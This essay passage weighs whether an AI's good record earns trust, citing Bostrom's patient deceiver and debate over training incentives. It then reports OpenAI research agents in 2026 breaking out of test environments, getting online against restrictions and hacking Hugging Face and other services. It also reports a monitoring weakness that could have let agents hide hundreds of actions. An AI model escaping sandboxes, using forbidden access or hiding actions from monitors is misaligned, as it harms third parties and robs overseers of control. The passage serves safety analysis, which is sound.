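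Whether odds of eight to one are good enough depends on what she would hand over. If the harm from betrayal would be more than eight times the benefit to her of a safe system, she should refuse, however long the record is. Sorting parking permits easily passes this test because the council can reverse the damage, but control of an army probably never would.

Barak and Edelman would dispute the 10%. They argue that a system learns whatever its training rewards, and that most training rewards one short task at a time. Software rewarded for each program it wrote would have no reason to accept a failure today to score better next month. On this view, long-term plans are unlikely to emerge unless they also help with the short tasks. This is a good reason to start with a lower figure, but a weaker one as companies train agents on longer projects. The dispute is about how companies train these systems,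 so another year of good behaviour cannot resolve it.

Bostrom's reasoning also applies to people. A politician who plans to abolish elections will behave well until she wins one. Voters cannot rule this out from her record, so constitutions limit what she can do in office. The equivalent for AI would be to restrict what a system can access. Barak and Edelman recommend more work on secure software partly because it also protects against human criminals. Researchers can also examine a model's inner workings, or stage situations in which it appears to have escaped supervision. The staged tests are informative only if the system can't tell they are staged.

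### What OpenAI's agents lost in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI traced the activity to a research model it had never intended to release. In many of the training environments, OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and no way to communicate, but they found ways to get online and communicate.

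The company then paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer. In September OpenAI said the pause put into practice its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard. Later that month another research model reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days.

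These agents took forbidden routes when they found them, and people noticed, so they were closer to the clumsy system in the table than to one that is patient in Bostrom's sense. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that today's systems reveal some of their faults before they have much power. But it also shows that a system's record can look cleaner than its behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since July and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

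METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, also found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Companies that correct only the misbehaviour they detect may also be left with faults that are harder to detect.

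OpenAI responded by restricting the models' freedom to act, and had cut off their internet access by the time training resumed on 1 October. It had also told teams of agents to try to escape so that it could repair the gaps they found. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but there may have been routes that were harder to exploit. This is useful evidence about the strength of the barriers, whatever the agents' goals may be.

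Use of OpenAI's ChatGPT kept growing over a period that included the break-ins. According to Mediasat, it had one billion monthly users in June and more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so the monthly total rose by at least 200 million. More than 100 million people were paying for it.

While OpenAI was restricting agents in its laboratories, it was giving customers' agents more freedom in homes and offices. On 29 September, two days before it resumed training, it launched "dots", agents that stay on all the time and act without a prompt, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. In December it extended them to its $20-a-month plan worldwide and switched them on by default for large companies. With a customer's permission, the agents can sign in to websites using her saved passwords. The two policies don't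 necessarily conflict, because the pause concerned OpenAI's most capable research models and the dots may run on others.

OpenAI kept some limits on its agents. Users have to confirm every payment, so the unsupervised purchases in *AI 2027* have not become normal here. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported that users can also watch an agent's tasks and stop them. Competition gives OpenAI a reason to relax these limits. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release as a move against Meta's assistant.

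The growth doesn't show that people trusted OpenAI more or forgave it. In June, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that public sentiment about AI was worsening as the number of users rose. People can dislike the AI industry and still use ChatGPT for help with a cover letter. Many users had probably never heard of the break-ins, and those who had could see that their own chatbot worked as well as before.

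OpenAI imposed the pauses and decided when they ended. Its subscribers could have cancelled, but the harm had fallen on other organisations, which were not subscribers. A failure that emptied the bank accounts of thousands of subscribers would be a much better test of how firmly people are attached to these agents.
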